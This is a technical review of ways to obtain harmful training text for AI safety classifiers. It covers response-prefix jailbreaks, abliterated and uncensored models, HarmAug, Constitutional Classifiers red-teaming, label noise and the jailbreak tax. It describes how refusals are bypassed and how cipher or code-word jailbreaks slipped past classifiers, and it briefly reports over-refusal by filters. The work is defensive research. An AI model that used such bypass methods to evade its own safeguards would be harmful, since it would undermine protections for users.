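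Qi and colleagues also changed the fine-tuning process, penalising large shifts in the probabilities of a reply's first five tokens much more than shifts in later tokens. After ordinary fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, Llama-2-7B-Chat's attack success rate was 88.9%. With the penalty it was 4.6%, and the model still learned harmless tasks nearly as well. A company that sells fine-tuning as a service could use the penalty because it controls the training, but someone who fine-tunes a downloaded model can leave it out.

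### Repeating results from 2024

Whether a builder can reproduce a published result depends mostly on who controls the model. A downloaded copy of the Gemma model that wrote HarmAug's instructions doesn't change, so anyone who has one can still use the prefix on it. Researchers have less control over hosted models. Anthropic scheduled Claude Sonnet 4, which Zhang and colleagues tested with harmful openings, for retirement on June 15, 2026. Its successors from Claude 4.6 onward reject prefixes. Anthropic lets researchers apply for continued access to some retired models, including Claude Opus 3 and Opus 4.1.

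Newer open-weight models still accept prefixes, and Struppek and colleagues measured high pooled success rates, which suggests that many remain vulnerable to repeated attempts. But a fixed phrase that worked 97% of the time on a small model from 2024 could do much worse on a model whose developer has used recovery training. Developers don't always disclose their safety data, so a builder may find this out only by testing the phrase.

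A filter that worked for one model may also fail on another. Recovery training teaches a model to refuse even after it has appeared to agree, sometimes mid-sentence. A filter that checks only the first few words would mislabel these replies as harmful text, so the builder has to check the whole reply.

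## How reliable the resulting data are

Text that passes every refusal filter can still be a bad training example. It may be mislabeled, repeat other examples, or contain factual errors. How much each fault matters depends on whether the data will train a guard model or a chat model, and whether the text is a request or an answer.

### Are the labels right?

*Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood* (2026) defines label noise as a mismatch between a dataset's labels and the truth, and cites an estimate that about 5% of labels in real-world datasets are wrong. An overall rate like this can mask much higher error rates in some parts of the data.

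Suppose a builder uses a prefix to collect 1,000 instructions on ten topics, one of which is tax fraud. Of these, 800 are harmful, 80 on each topic. The other 200 are harmless because the model refused after a few words or wrote something tame. If the builder labels all 1,000 as harmful, 20% of the labels are wrong. So the builder labels them with a teacher guard instead, which correctly flags 90% of the harmful instructions and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones.

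| Teacher's label | Really harmful | Really harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 720 | 10 | 730 |
| Harmless | 80 | 190 | 270 |

Now only 90 labels (9%) are wrong. But 80 of those errors are among the 270 items labelled harmless, so about 30% of that group is harmful.

At the same 9% noise rate, a student can learn different things depending on which 80 harmful instructions the teacher missed. If the misses are spread evenly, every topic has 72 correct labels and 8 wrong ones, and the student will probably learn the majority pattern. But if the teacher doesn't recognise tax fraud at all, it labels every tax fraud request "harmless", and the student learns to let those requests through.

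Language models' errors tend to be systematic rather than random. *Calibrating Pre-trained Language Classifiers on LLM-generated Noisy Labels via Iterative Refinement* (2025) compared a language model's mistakes with artificial random noise on a set of semantic relationships. The error rates were similar, but only the model's mistakes followed the relationships between the classes. If this carries over to safety data, a teacher model's errors will cluster in particular kinds of harm.

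*Prompt Candidates, then Distill* (2025) gives a theoretical reason to expect a student to inherit such errors. In its model of noisy training data, a teacher predicts a class correctly if the correct label outnumbers each wrong one by a certain margin. A student trained only on the teacher's top choice needs the same margin, but if it learns from the teacher's two most likely labels, the correct label only has to be the most common one. Using two labels might help a guard that sorts requests into many categories, but it wouldn't help one that chooses only between "harmful" and "harmless", because those would always be the top two. HarmAug keeps only the top choice, so a request the teacher scored at 0.51 gets the same label as one it scored at 0.99.

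#### What students inherit from HarmAug's teacher

In *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification*, Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues (2026) used Llama-Guard-3, which was also HarmAug's teacher, to label about 97,000 prompts from 24 public datasets. They then trained several small models on the labels. Their test set had 6,361 prompts with labels that did not come from the teacher. The teacher flagged 73.6% of the harmful prompts, and a student with half a billion parameters flagged 70.8%. The table gives F1 scores by category on the part of the test set with the most balanced mix of harms.

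| Category | Teacher (8 billion parameters) | Student (0.5 billion) | Student (66 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical harm | 0.775 | 0.698 | 0.703 |
| Sexual content | 0.734 | 0.631 | 0.646 |
| Self-harm | 0.684 | 0.542 | 0.671 |
| Hate and defamation | 0.513 | 0.463 | 0.482 |
| Harmful advice | 0.416 | 0.419 | 0.309 |
| Sensitive information | 0.389 | 0.416 | 0.366 |
| Nonviolent crime | 0.384 | 0.354 | 0.323 |

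The student models are weakest in the same three categories as their teacher. They may have inherited the teacher's errors, or these categories may be hard in general. Cruz Filho and colleagues lean toward the second explanation and suspect that the category definitions are part of the problem. They also had to map other benchmarks' categories onto their own, and nobody has compared the result with human judgement.

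Cruz Filho and colleagues found two clear weaknesses in the teacher. It often failed to apply the sensitive-information category in a collection of 1,711 synthetic texts that all contained personal details. It also marked as safe about 240 requests from two collections that contain only harmful requests. The researchers corrected the first group with a hand-written rule. For the second, they consulted a smaller guard model and the original datasets' categories, and dropped 90 requests that they could not resolve with either.

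These corrections made no clear difference. When Cruz Filho and colleagues retrained their cheapest neural student without them, its average F1 rose by 0.02 on one part of the test set and fell by 0.01 on another. This was a single training run, and the corrections affected fewer than 3% of the training prompts, so the result is weak evidence about datasets with more noise.

A student can also do better than its teacher if it has other labels to learn from, as HarmAug's student did. The student's F1 on ToxicChat was 0.628, compared with the teacher's 0.486. But both failed on at least one type of attack, the numeric-code attack.

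Errors that a student inherits from its teacher don't show up in testing if the teacher also labels the test set. In the tax fraud example, a student that copied its teacher perfectly would score 100% on such a test while missing every fraud request. For this reason, Cruz Filho and colleagues never ran the teacher on their test set. HarmAug's four benchmarks also came with their own labels, but its red-teaming experiment used the teacher to rate the final requests, so its score of 0.82 measures agreement with the teacher.

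The same caution applies to relabelling. *Protect* (2025) used a teacher model to review existing safety labels, and the model changed about 21% of them, mostly from unsafe to safe. The paper treats these changes as corrections, and many probably were, but a teacher that overlooks a certain kind of harm would also change labels from unsafe to safe.

#### Refusals and harmless items

Labelling text by what the builder asked for is riskier than using a teacher. *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026) had models without refusals rewrite 200 forum posts that OpenAI's moderation tool had flagged as harmful. The tool flagged only 184 of the rewrites, so labelling them all harmful would have been wrong for 8% of them by the tool's standard. A model with no harmful original to follow could well produce harmless text more often.

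The data also contain refusals. About 3% of Gemma's prefilled outputs contained a stock refusal phrase, so a builder who kept every output would have about 3,000 refusals among 100,000 supposed user requests. A teacher guard would probably label these harmless, so they would be useless as training data but not misleading.

A refusal that comes late in an answer is harder to handle. "Harmful" is the right label for an answer that gives harmful details before refusing, and such examples might even train a guard not to rely on refusal wording. But if the answer only promises details before refusing, the same label trains the guard to block refusals. Labeling refusal separately from harm, as Rao and colleagues did, therefore helps.

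### Is the text varied?

A hundred thousand correctly labelled instructions are much less useful if most of them reword the same few ideas. Lee and colleagues measured the variety of HarmAug's instructions by converting each one into a set of numbers that represents its meaning and grouping those that lay close together. The original WildGuard prompts formed 65 clusters, and adding Gemma's instructions increased the number to 332.

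The increase in clusters suggests that Gemma wrote about subjects that the original data barely covered, but some of it may come only from the larger size of the dataset. The clustering method forms a group wherever enough points lie close together, so adding 100,000 instructions can turn sparse points into a cluster. Comparing two samples of equal size would have avoided this problem. The number of clusters also doesn't measure whether real users ask about the new subjects.

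Lee and colleagues also trained students on between 20,000 and 100,000 synthetic examples. Average AUPRC was highest with 100,000, but each addition helped less than the one before, which they attribute to possible redundancy. A simple model shows how redundancy could have this effect. If a language model can produce $N$ different instructions, all equally likely, then $n$ outputs contain on average

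$$N\left[1-\left(1-\frac{1}{N}\right)^{n}\right]$$

different ones. With an invented $N$ of 50,000, the first 20,000 outputs contain about 16,500 different instructions. By the time the builder goes from 80,000 outputs to 100,000, the last 20,000 add only about 3,300 new ones. A real model produces some ideas far more often than others, so repeats would start sooner.

Gains can also shrink because the student is close to the best it can do, or because the teacher's errors limit it no matter how much data is added. The curve alone doesn't show the cause. Lee and colleagues suggest showing the model its earlier instructions when asking for new ones, which would help only if redundancy is the cause.

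#### Using several models

Mixing text from several models is another way to get more variety. In *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, Schaffelder and Gatt (2025) studied this by having language models answer ordinary questions that already had human-written answers. On a scale where higher scores mean less overlap in wording between answers, the human text scored 89.15 and the synthetic text 79.60. Larger models did not write significantly more varied text than smaller ones, so using a bigger generator may not make the data more varied.

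In one experiment, Llama models fine-tuned on synthetic answers from several source models predicted human-written text better than those fine-tuned on answers from a single model, and their own output was more varied. The same may not be true of harmful text, but mixing sources would take little effort to test. Lee and colleagues tested six generators for HarmAug, always one at a time, so it is unknown whether a mixture would have done better.

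#### Synthetic insults

The clearest warning about machine-written toxic text comes from *‹think› So let's replace this phrase with insult... ‹/think›* (Pletenev, Moskovskiy and Panchenko, September 2025), a study of detoxification, the task of rewriting an abusive sentence politely without changing its meaning. Training a model for this takes pairs of abusive and neutral sentences. Pletenev and colleagues started from neutral sentences and had language models write the abusive versions. The models' refusals had been disabled by activation patching, which changes a model's internal activations, rather than by prefixes.

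They trained the same small model on each synthetic dataset and on human-written data, then tested it on human-written abuse. The joint score in the table combines how well the model removed the abuse, how much of the meaning it kept and how fluent the result was.

| Source of the abusive text | Distinct insults in training data | Joint score |
|---|---|---|
| People | 390 | 0.481 |
| Models rewriting neutral sentences | 293 to 367 | 0.428 to 0.459 |
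| Models rewriting negative reviews | 326 to 386 | 0.322 to 0.362 |

Every model trained on synthetic text did worse than the one trained on human text. Pletenev and colleagues attribute this to the synthetic text's narrow vocabulary. Counts of distinct insults understate how narrow it was because they don't show how often each insult was repeated. One Qwen model used a single swear word 15,413 times, while the most common swear word in the human data appeared 6,080 times.

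But vocabulary can't be the whole explanation. One Qwen dataset had 386 distinct insults, almost as many as the human dataset, yet the model trained on it scored only 0.338. Among the datasets made from reviews, the one with the fewest insults produced the best score. The reviews were already negative, and adding abuse often changed their meaning, so the model learned from pairs of sentences that didn't match. Pletenev and colleagues acknowledge that this mismatch caused much of the drop.

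Pletenev and colleagues' results don't contradict HarmAug's gains, because their experiment replaced human-written abuse with synthetic abuse, while HarmAug added synthetic instructions to an existing dataset. Narrow data can still help when the original examples remain in the training set. A builder who has no original examples should expect results closer to those of Pletenev and colleagues. However, a guard only has to recognise abuse, so it may need less variety than a model that has to rewrite it.

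#### Rare kinds of harm

A dataset can be varied overall and still contain very little of one kind of harm. In Cruz Filho and colleagues' data, self-harm was the rarest category, with about 1,300 prompts. They compensated by giving rare categories more weight in training. Each category's positive examples counted more by a factor of

$$\min\left(12, \sqrt{\frac{\text{prompts outside the category}}{\text{prompts in the category}}}\right)$$

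A category that makes up 1% of the data gets a weight of $\sqrt{99}$, or about 10. Removing the weights lowered the cheapest neural student's F1 for self-harm from 0.573 to 0.196, a far larger drop than any other tested change caused. Weighting gets more out of a few examples, but it can't supply missing ones. An affirmative prefix could help produce those if the builder asks for the rare category by name.

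### Is the content accurate?

Harmful instructions contain few factual claims, and an error in one usually doesn't change whether a guard should flag the request. A guard should flag a request for help poisoning someone even if the substance it names is harmless. Errors matter mainly when a request depends on specialised knowledge. In Choi and colleagues' financial data, for example, a request that misused the word "haircut" would not help a guard recognise harmful requests that use the term correctly.

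Harmful answers can contain false claims, but this often matters little for training a guard model. A guard should usually block weapons instructions even if they contain a mistake, because it cannot check them and another attempt might be correct. Accuracy matters more in preference pairs, because if the rejected answers are all harmful and full of errors, training may push the chat model away from errors as well as from harm. Accuracy matters most to a researcher who wants to know how much real help a jailbroken model could give.

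#### The jailbreak tax

It is hard to tell whether an answer to a dangerous question is correct, so Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, used harmless questions with known answers. They instructed or fine-tuned models to refuse questions about biology or mathematics. For one test they instead reworded maths problems to mention things like bombs, which made Claude 3.5 Haiku refuse most of them. They then jailbroke the models and measured how many answers were right.

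The jailbreak tax is the fraction of a model's normal accuracy that is lost:

$$\text{jailbreak tax} = \frac{A_{\text{normal}} - A_{\text{jailbroken}}}{A_{\text{normal}}}$$

Here $A_{\text{normal}}$ is the model's accuracy before it was made to refuse, and $A_{\text{jailbroken}}$ is its accuracy on the questions where the jailbreak got an answer. If accuracy falls from 90% to 60%, the tax is one third. Refusals don't count toward the tax, so it would still be one third if the jailbreak got answers to only half of the questions, even though the model would then answer only 30% of all questions correctly.

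Nikolić and colleagues tested eight jailbreaks on five sets of questions and found accuracy losses of up to 92%. The largest losses came from methods that use another language model to rewrite the request repeatedly. Other methods barely reduced accuracy, including fine-tuning the model to stop refusing and showing it many examples of compliance. A jailbreak's success rate did not predict how much accuracy the model lost. On the reworded maths problems, for example, two methods got answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku more than 99% of the time, yet jailbreaks reduced its accuracy by up to 26%. People building a dataset this way therefore can't assume the answers are good just because the model rarely refuses.

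None of the eight jailbreaks was a response prefix. There is some reason to expect a low jailbreak tax from a prefix, because it leaves the request unchanged, and the most obvious way for a jailbreak to damage an answer is by garbling the question.

In May 2026, Zhu, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic measured how much accuracy newer models lose when jailbroken. For *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, they applied 28 jailbreaks to Claude models and tested the models on five sets of biology questions. Claude Haiku 4.5, the least capable model tested, lost 33.1% of its normal accuracy on average. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 7.7% when allowed the most thinking before answering.

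Nikolić and colleagues had found no such benefit from capability. In their tests, jailbreaks reduced the performance of a Llama model with 405 billion parameters about as much as that of one with 8 billion. The results may differ because of the jailbreaks used. Of the 28 that Zhu and colleagues tested, 19 were ciphers, which encode the question. A weak model may fail just because it can't decode the question, and a better model decodes more of them, so its performance drops less. A prefix requires no decoding, so capability can't help in this way. Zhu and colleagues' other nine jailbreaks are a closer comparison. The ones they describe in detail reduced Haiku 4.5's performance a fair amount but mostly reduced that of the more capable models by less than 10%.

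The loss was greater on reasoning than on recall. Averaged over all the models, it was 21.8% on the questions that needed the most reasoning and 12.0% on those that needed the least. Zhu and colleagues call this pattern suggestive because there were only five sets of questions, which also differed in other ways.

Their figures may also be lower than those a dataset builder would see, because they tried ten ways of asking the questions for each jailbreak and kept the best result, while a builder would normally use only one way. They tested only Claude models and assumed that losses on harmless biology questions carry over to harmful ones.

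#### Accuracy after a prefix

Struppek and colleagues measured how prefixes affect accuracy, although on harmless questions that the models would have answered anyway. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b normally scored 96.2%. When they started its reply in a way that skipped its reasoning stage, almost every kind of prefix lowered its score by 10 to 54 percentage points. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the average drop was 14.8 points.

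Two Qwen3-Next models kept their ability to reason at length. Most prefixes lowered their scores on the maths problems little or not at all, and a few raised them slightly. The prefixes that lowered scores more were mainly those that broke up the text, and these also tended to be poor jailbreaks.

Skipping the reasoning probably caused most of the drop in accuracy, and the wording of the prefix probably caused little of it. The experiment can't confirm this, because Struppek and colleagues did not report a test of gpt-oss with its reasoning skipped and no prefix, and because the comparison involves different models. Still, a builder who wants accurate answers from a reasoning model has good reason to let it reason first and to check that the prefix hasn't prevented this.

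These losses may matter less for harmful answers than for mathematics. Struppek and colleagues point out that many harmful requests call for factual knowledge and little reasoning. They expect most of the harmful answers they collected to be correct, because the models are usually accurate on harmless questions, but they did not check this.

#### Convincing but wrong answers

In *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models*, Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues (2026) checked harmful answers with software that splits an answer into steps, searches the web for evidence on each step, and tests whether the steps are in a workable order. A language model then combines the results into a score for how usable the answer is.

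They applied this to multi-step answers that four existing datasets had recorded as successful jailbreaks. The software rejected 26 of 51 in one dataset and 15 of 68 in another. It rejected 17 of 49 from WildGuard's data, which HarmAug also uses for training, and none of 77 from the fourth dataset. Nobody has settled whether the software or the original label was right in each case. For a guard model, most of the 17 may not be errors, because flawed instructions for something harmful can still deserve the label "harmful".

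Ordinary judges are poor at noticing such flaws. Wu and colleagues collected 154 answers in which a model gave deliberately wrong information instead of refusing. Five other automatic judges accepted between 57.1% and 95.5% of them as successful jailbreaks. The new software accepted fewer, but still 42.2%. Nobody had confirmed that all 154 answers were wrong. The highest rate came from StrongREJECT, which rates how specific and convincing an answer is, and a well-made false answer is both. Factual errors therefore can't explain the low StrongREJECT scores for prefilled answers in Chae and colleagues' work, and high scores would not have shown that the answers were true.

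*How Real is Your Jailbreak?* (2026) also argues that harmful-looking content isn't enough to make a jailbreak successful, and it judges answers on accuracy and substance. *JailMeter* (2026) points out that jailbreak research uses inconsistent criteria. Anyone who combines answers from several published datasets may therefore be mixing different definitions of success under one label.

### Which checks find which faults

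| Fault | Useful check |
|---|---|
| Wrong labels overall | People relabel a random sample |
| Wrong labels on one topic | People relabel a sample from every topic, or an unrelated guard labels the data again |
| Hidden refusals | A classifier judges refusal separately from harm, using the whole text |
| Repeated ideas | Software removes near-duplicates and compares clusters in samples of equal size |
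| Narrow style | The builder tests the finished model on human-written text |
| False or unusable answers | Experts or search-based software check the individual steps |

How many items people should check depends on what the builder wants to find. If 9% of labels are wrong, a random sample of 400 will usually give an estimate within about three percentage points. But a topic that makes up 1% of the dataset would supply only about four of those items, too few to reveal that the teacher misses the topic entirely. Sampling each topic separately solves this but takes more work.

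Human review finds errors that automatic filters miss. For *ATBench* (2026), a safety benchmark made of records of AI agents at work, five reviewers checked the whole dataset after automatic filtering. They changed only a few of the safe or unsafe verdicts, but among the records that stayed unsafe, they made 165 corrections to more detailed labels, such as the source of the risk. A guard model that only blocks or allows might not need this level of review, but without it, one that reports the kind of harm would learn from incorrect labels.

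Fact-checking is the most expensive check. Wu and colleagues' software costs about $200 per 1,000 answers, so checking 100,000 would cost about $20,000. The software also tends to pass answers that are correct but too vague to follow. A builder collecting harmful instructions would do better to spend this money checking labels and variety. A builder collecting harmful answers can start by checking a sample and pay for more only if the training requires accurate answers.

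## Other ways to obtain harmful training text

A response prefix gets past refusals one reply at a time and leaves the model unchanged. A builder can instead use a model that doesn't refuse, train a small generator to write one kind of harmful text, or collect text that people wrote. The choice depends partly on access, because leading developers rarely share their least restricted models.

### Helpful-only models

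A helpful-only model is a developer's internal version of a model, trained to follow instructions but not to refuse. Anthropic used one to write the training data for its January 2025 paper *Constitutional Classifiers*, so Anthropic did not need a prefix.

The process starts with a list of categories, which Anthropic calls a constitution. In the version for chemical weapons, the harmful categories include acquiring restricted chemicals, and the harmless ones include listing common medications and explaining high-school chemistry. The helpful-only model writes requests that cover the whole list, then writes both harmful and harmless answers to each request. Even a helpful-only model sometimes refuses, so another language model removes refusals from the requests and answers.

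HarmAug used three models to write its training text, and its harmless answers were all meant to be refusals. Anthropic used the same model to write both harmful and harmless answers, and filtered the refusals out of the harmless ones. A classifier trained on these answers should be less likely to treat refusal wording as a sign of safety, the weakness Feng and colleagues found in WildGuard.

Software then varies the text while keeping its meaning. It translates and paraphrases it, changes the surrounding instructions, and rewrites requests in the style of known jailbreaks, sometimes combining these changes. Anthropic also gave a helpful-only model descriptions of known jailbreaks and had it invent new ones. More training data and more kinds of variation generally made the classifiers more robust, while leaving out the harmless half of the list made them less robust. To reduce false alarms,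 Anthropic added harmless requests from contractors. It kept some details of the process secret for security, so outsiders can't reproduce it exactly.

#### What the classifiers achieved

Anthropic first tested a version that prioritized robustness above all else. It offered rewards for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to nearly every forbidden question on a subject. An estimated 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours on ten questions about weapons. None found a method that got all ten answered in at least half the detail a helpful-only model gives. But this version refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, far too much for a real product.

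The second version used smaller classifiers and a longer list of harmless categories. It cut the success rate of automatically generated jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. Refusals of ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, a statistically insignificant change in a sample of 5,000 conversations, and compute use rose by 23.7%. Anthropic's February 2025 announcement describes a week-long public test in which 339 people attacked a guarded model. Four got answers to all eight questions, one of them using a universal jailbreak.

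Refusals also interfered with grading this test. Anthropic had Claude compare each answer with one from a model without safeguards, and Claude refused to grade about 1% of submissions, and 10% for one question. Grading them all would have changed few results, but anyone who labels harmful text with a safety-tuned model should expect some refusals.

#### Later versions

The successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++*, makes its training data the same way but uses the classifiers differently. Attackers had learned to scatter a harmful request through harmless text, or to have Claude answer in code words, so a classifier that read only the request or only the answer missed the harm. Anthropic therefore had the request classifier read the answer as well, which required no special training. Human testers found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 attempts on the old design and 2 in 226,000 on the new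 one. The rate fell by more than half, but the counts are so small that, if the two designs were equally strong, chance would produce a split at least this favourable to the new design about a quarter of the time.

In the final system, a low-compute probe of Claude's activations screens every conversation and passes suspicious ones to a stronger classifier. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, this system refuses 0.05% of harmless requests and increases compute by about 1%. Testers found one serious weakness in 198,000 attempts.

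A guard with a low average error rate can still make frequent errors on one subject. The 2025 classifiers increased refusals more noticeably for chemistry questions. In June 2026, Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reported that asking Claude Fable 5 "What is protein?" switched the user to a less capable model, though the question soon worked normally. Whatever data those filters were trained on, the example shows why a guard's training set needs plenty of harmless text on the same subjects as the harmful text.

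Anthropic's tests show that data from the helpful-only model can train a strong classifier. Anthropic did not compare this data with data from another source, so prefilled data might have worked just as well.

### Open models without refusals

Anyone with suitable hardware can download an open-weight model that doesn't refuse. It may be an abliterated model, one fine-tuned to comply, or a base model. Using one may raise ethical and legal questions.

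#### Abliterated models compared with prefixes

Struppek and colleagues put their harmful requests, five times each and without a prefix, to abliterated versions of three models. Two Qwen3-Next models gave harmful answers to 78.2% and 91.6% of the requests, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b did so for 98.3%. The original models reached roughly the same rates only when the researchers pooled all 115 prefilled attempts. Using an abliterated model therefore probably wastes far fewer attempts than using a fixed prefix.

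An abliterated model may not write better answers than a prefilled one, however. In the preliminary comparison described earlier, GPT-5.2 usually preferred the abliterated model's answers for both Qwen models but the prefilled answers for gpt-oss-120b. Struppek and colleagues could pick the best of up to 115 prefilled answers but of only five abliterated ones. This advantage for prefilling makes the Qwen result more convincing and the gpt-oss result less so. They also note that abliteration may damage a model's general ability. A builder who can run both versions of a model would do best to compare them on a small batch of the text the dataset needs.

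Struppek and colleagues also used a publicly available abliterated model to write most of their prefixes, so the two methods can work together.

#### Models fine-tuned to comply

A model that never refuses can still write harmless text. For *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks*, Chu and colleagues used a seven-billion-parameter "uncensored" model trained to comply with any request. The model wrote 100 questions in each of ten categories of harm. People cut these to 50 per category, and the model answered each question five times. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 1,357 of the 2,500 answers, or 54%.

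Two people checked 400 of the flagged answers and judged all of them harmful. The tool may have missed other harmful answers, so the real yield could be higher. The yield also seems to vary a lot by subject, since the finished set contained 225 answers in one self-harm category and only 46 in threatening harassment. Anyone who wanted equal numbers in each category would have to generate far more text for some than for others.

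Builders who already have some harmful examples can fine-tune a generator on them. *Can Open-source LLMs Enhance Data Synthesis for Toxic Detection?* (2024) describes how a company did this for its moderation system. With prompting alone, Gemma refused to write hate speech, two Llama models succeeded at most 10% of the time, and Mistral succeeded at least 85% of the time. The researchers then fine-tuned Mistral on 3,000 harmful and 3,000 harmless examples covering hate speech, violence and sexual content, and used its output to help train a small classifier.

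| Kind of harm | Classifier's F1, Mistral prompted only | Classifier's F1, Mistral fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 0.534 | 0.835 |
| Hate speech | 0.608 | 0.672 |
| Violence | 0.700 | 0.713 |
| Self-harm | 0.560 | 0.541 |

The gain was very large for sexual content and much smaller for hate speech and violence. The self-harm score didn't improve, possibly because the fine-tuning data didn't cover self-harm. Adding GPT-written positive examples to the mixture raised that score to 0.788.

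Mixing the three kinds of harm was important. When the researchers fine-tuned Mistral on hate speech alone, the classifier scored at most 0.590, worse than with no fine-tuning. The fine-tuned models also repeated themselves, especially after many passes through the data, and occasionally produced random strings of characters.

Unlike using a prefix, fine-tuning also creates a new model that answers harmful requests, and someone else could steal or misuse it.

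### HarmAug's six generators

Lee and colleagues tested directly whether an unrestricted model writes better training data. They generated harmful instructions with six models and trained a student guard model three times on each model's data.

| Generator | Parameters | Training | Average F1 | Average AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new data | | | 0.7274 | 0.7962 |
| Gemma-1.1 | 2 billion | Safety-tuned | 0.7357 | 0.8362 |
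| Phi-3.5 | 3.8 billion | Safety-tuned | 0.7295 | 0.8223 |
| Llama-2 | 7 billion | Fine-tuned on 100 harmful examples | 0.7386 | 0.8213 |
| Mistral-0.3 | 7 billion | Instruction-tuned | 0.7342 | 0.8207 |
| Llama-3.1 | 8 billion | Safety-tuned | 0.7345 | 0.8194 |
| Llama-3.1 | 8 billion | Base model | 0.7348 | 0.8122 |

All six models received the same prefix, including the base model and the fine-tuned Llama-2, which probably didn't need it.

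Gemma, the smallest model, gave the best AUPRC. Its lead over Phi-3.5 is 0.014, a little over twice the standard deviation between runs. The other five are so close together that their order means little. The fine-tuned Llama-2 gave the best F1, but its lead of 0.003 over Gemma could easily be due to chance.

Most of Gemma's lead comes from ToxicChat, a benchmark of messages that real users sent to a chatbot. The student trained on Gemma's instructions had an AUPRC of 0.7553 there, compared with 0.6588 for the student trained on the base model's instructions. The base model's data made the student worse than it was with no new data (0.6837). On the other three benchmarks, both students averaged 0.863.

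Lee and colleagues don't explain the ranking, but there is little reason to expect an unrestricted model to rank first. The prefix already gets past nearly all of Gemma's refusals, so using a model without refusals could add almost nothing to the yield. The instructions are only a sentence long, so a larger model's extra knowledge may not help much either.

How closely the instructions resemble real users' messages may matter more. A base model is not trained to follow instructions, so it may drift from the kind of request the prompt asks for. This would fit its low score on ToxicChat, but Lee and colleagues did not test this explanation.

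Builders have more reason to use an unrestricted model when they need harmful answers than when they need only harmful requests. Answers are longer and require more knowledge, and a fixed prefix obtained answers from Llama-3.1 much less reliably than it obtained requests from Gemma. HarmAug and the Qwen Team both got their harmful answers from models that did not refuse.

### A small generator for abusive text

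*ToxiGAN* (Li, Fillies and Paschke, January 2026) describes a way to generate toxic text without asking a large language model for it. The language model writes only neutral sentences, and much smaller networks, one for each category of abuse, write the toxic ones. Li and colleagues chose this design partly because jailbreaking a language model raises safety concerns and may break a provider's rules.

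ToxiGAN is a generative adversarial network, in which generators write text while another network, the discriminator, learns to tell it from real text. Each generator first learns from real abusive posts in its category. Its training then alternates between two steps. In the first, the generator for category $i$ minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{x \in B}\, \cos\big(\Phi(G_i(z)),\, \Phi(x)\big)\Big]$$

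where $G_i(z)$ is the text it writes from a random input $z$, $B$ is a set of neutral sentences, and $\Phi$ turns a text into numbers that represent its meaning. The cosine measures how similar two meanings are, so this step pushes the new text away from the neutral sentence it most resembles. On its own, the step could reward gibberish, which also differs from neutral sentences. The second step therefore minimises

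$$\mathbb{E}\big[1 - D_i(G_i(z))\big]$$

where $D_i$ is the probability the discriminator gives to the text being a real example of category $i$. This pulls the text back toward the way people really write.

Li and colleagues tested the method on four English datasets from Twitter, Gab, Reddit and Discord. They kept half of the labelled training data, replaced the other half with text from different sources, and trained two standard classifiers, BERT and RoBERTa. The table shows F1 on the toxic categories, averaged over the four datasets and five runs.

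| Added text | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.0 | 46.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 42.7 | 45.6 |
| GPT-4o | 43.9 | 47.0 |
| Existing posts translated into German and back | 45.6 | 47.2 |
| Mistral, shown five examples | 45.5 | 47.9 |
| ToxiGAN | 46.7 | 48.4 |
| Real labelled posts | 46.4 | 48.8 |

Text from ToxiGAN worked about as well as real posts and slightly better than text from the other synthetic sources. Adding text from GPT-4.1 was worse than adding nothing. Li and colleagues suspect that safety training made the GPT models' text too mild, which is plausible because Mistral, a less restricted model, did better. But they appear to have used the smallest version of GPT-4.1, so its limited ability may also explain the poor result. Translating existing posts into German and back worked nearly as well as using Mistral and required no new toxic text.

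None of the language models in the comparison received a response prefix, so we can't tell whether ToxiGAN would outperform a prefixed model. ToxiGAN also needs real abusive posts to start from, so it can extend a labelled dataset but can't create one from scratch. Its generators are LSTMs, an older and much smaller kind of network than a modern language model. They can imitate short posts but would probably struggle to write a detailed answer to a harmful request.

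### Text that people wrote

Human-written text shows how people phrase harmful requests and abuse, and Pletenev and colleagues found it better than synthetic text for training a detoxification model. The main obstacle is cost. *Can Open-source LLMs Enhance Data Synthesis for Toxic Detection?* reports that its team's costs for labelling real data were in the millions of dollars. Anthropic paid about $95,000 in its first jailbreak contest and received 113 reports, which is very little text for the money, even though each report describes an attack rather than a single training example.

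Chu and colleagues ran a small test of whether synthetic text can stand in for human text. They used the rewritten forum posts mentioned earlier, 184 of which the moderation tool still flagged as harmful. They gave nine language models each original post and its rewrite, along with nine harmless tasks such as translation, and counted how many of the tasks led to a harmful response.

The averages for the two versions differed by no more than 0.1 for any model. Google's Gemini-3-Pro, for example, gave 3.18 harmful responses per original post and 3.10 per rewrite. Chu and colleagues concluded that synthetic text was suitable for their experiments.

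This doesn't contradict Pletenev and colleagues, because Chu and colleagues measured how existing models respond to harmful text rather than training a classifier on it. Each rewrite also kept the meaning of a real post, so the synthetic set covered the same subjects as the original. A model writing without source posts may repeat the same few ideas. Builders with some real examples could therefore get more varied data by rewriting them than by asking for new text, but they would still have to check that the rewrites were harmful.

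### Choosing a source

| Source | Best suited to | Who can use it | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response prefix | Large numbers of harmful requests | People who run open-weight models, and customers of services that accept prefixes | Harmful answers are less reliable and may lack detail |
| Helpful-only model | Requests and answers that follow a detailed safety policy | Developers and anyone they give access to | Few outsiders can get one |
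| Abliterated or fine-tuned model | Harmful answers, including rejected answers for preference pairs | Anyone with the hardware to run one | Quality varies, and the model will help with other harmful tasks too |
| Base model | Harmful answers, when nothing less restricted is available | Anyone with the hardware to run one | It follows instructions poorly |
| Specialised generator such as ToxiGAN | Short abusive posts in categories with few examples | Teams that already have labelled abuse | It needs its own training and covers a narrow range |
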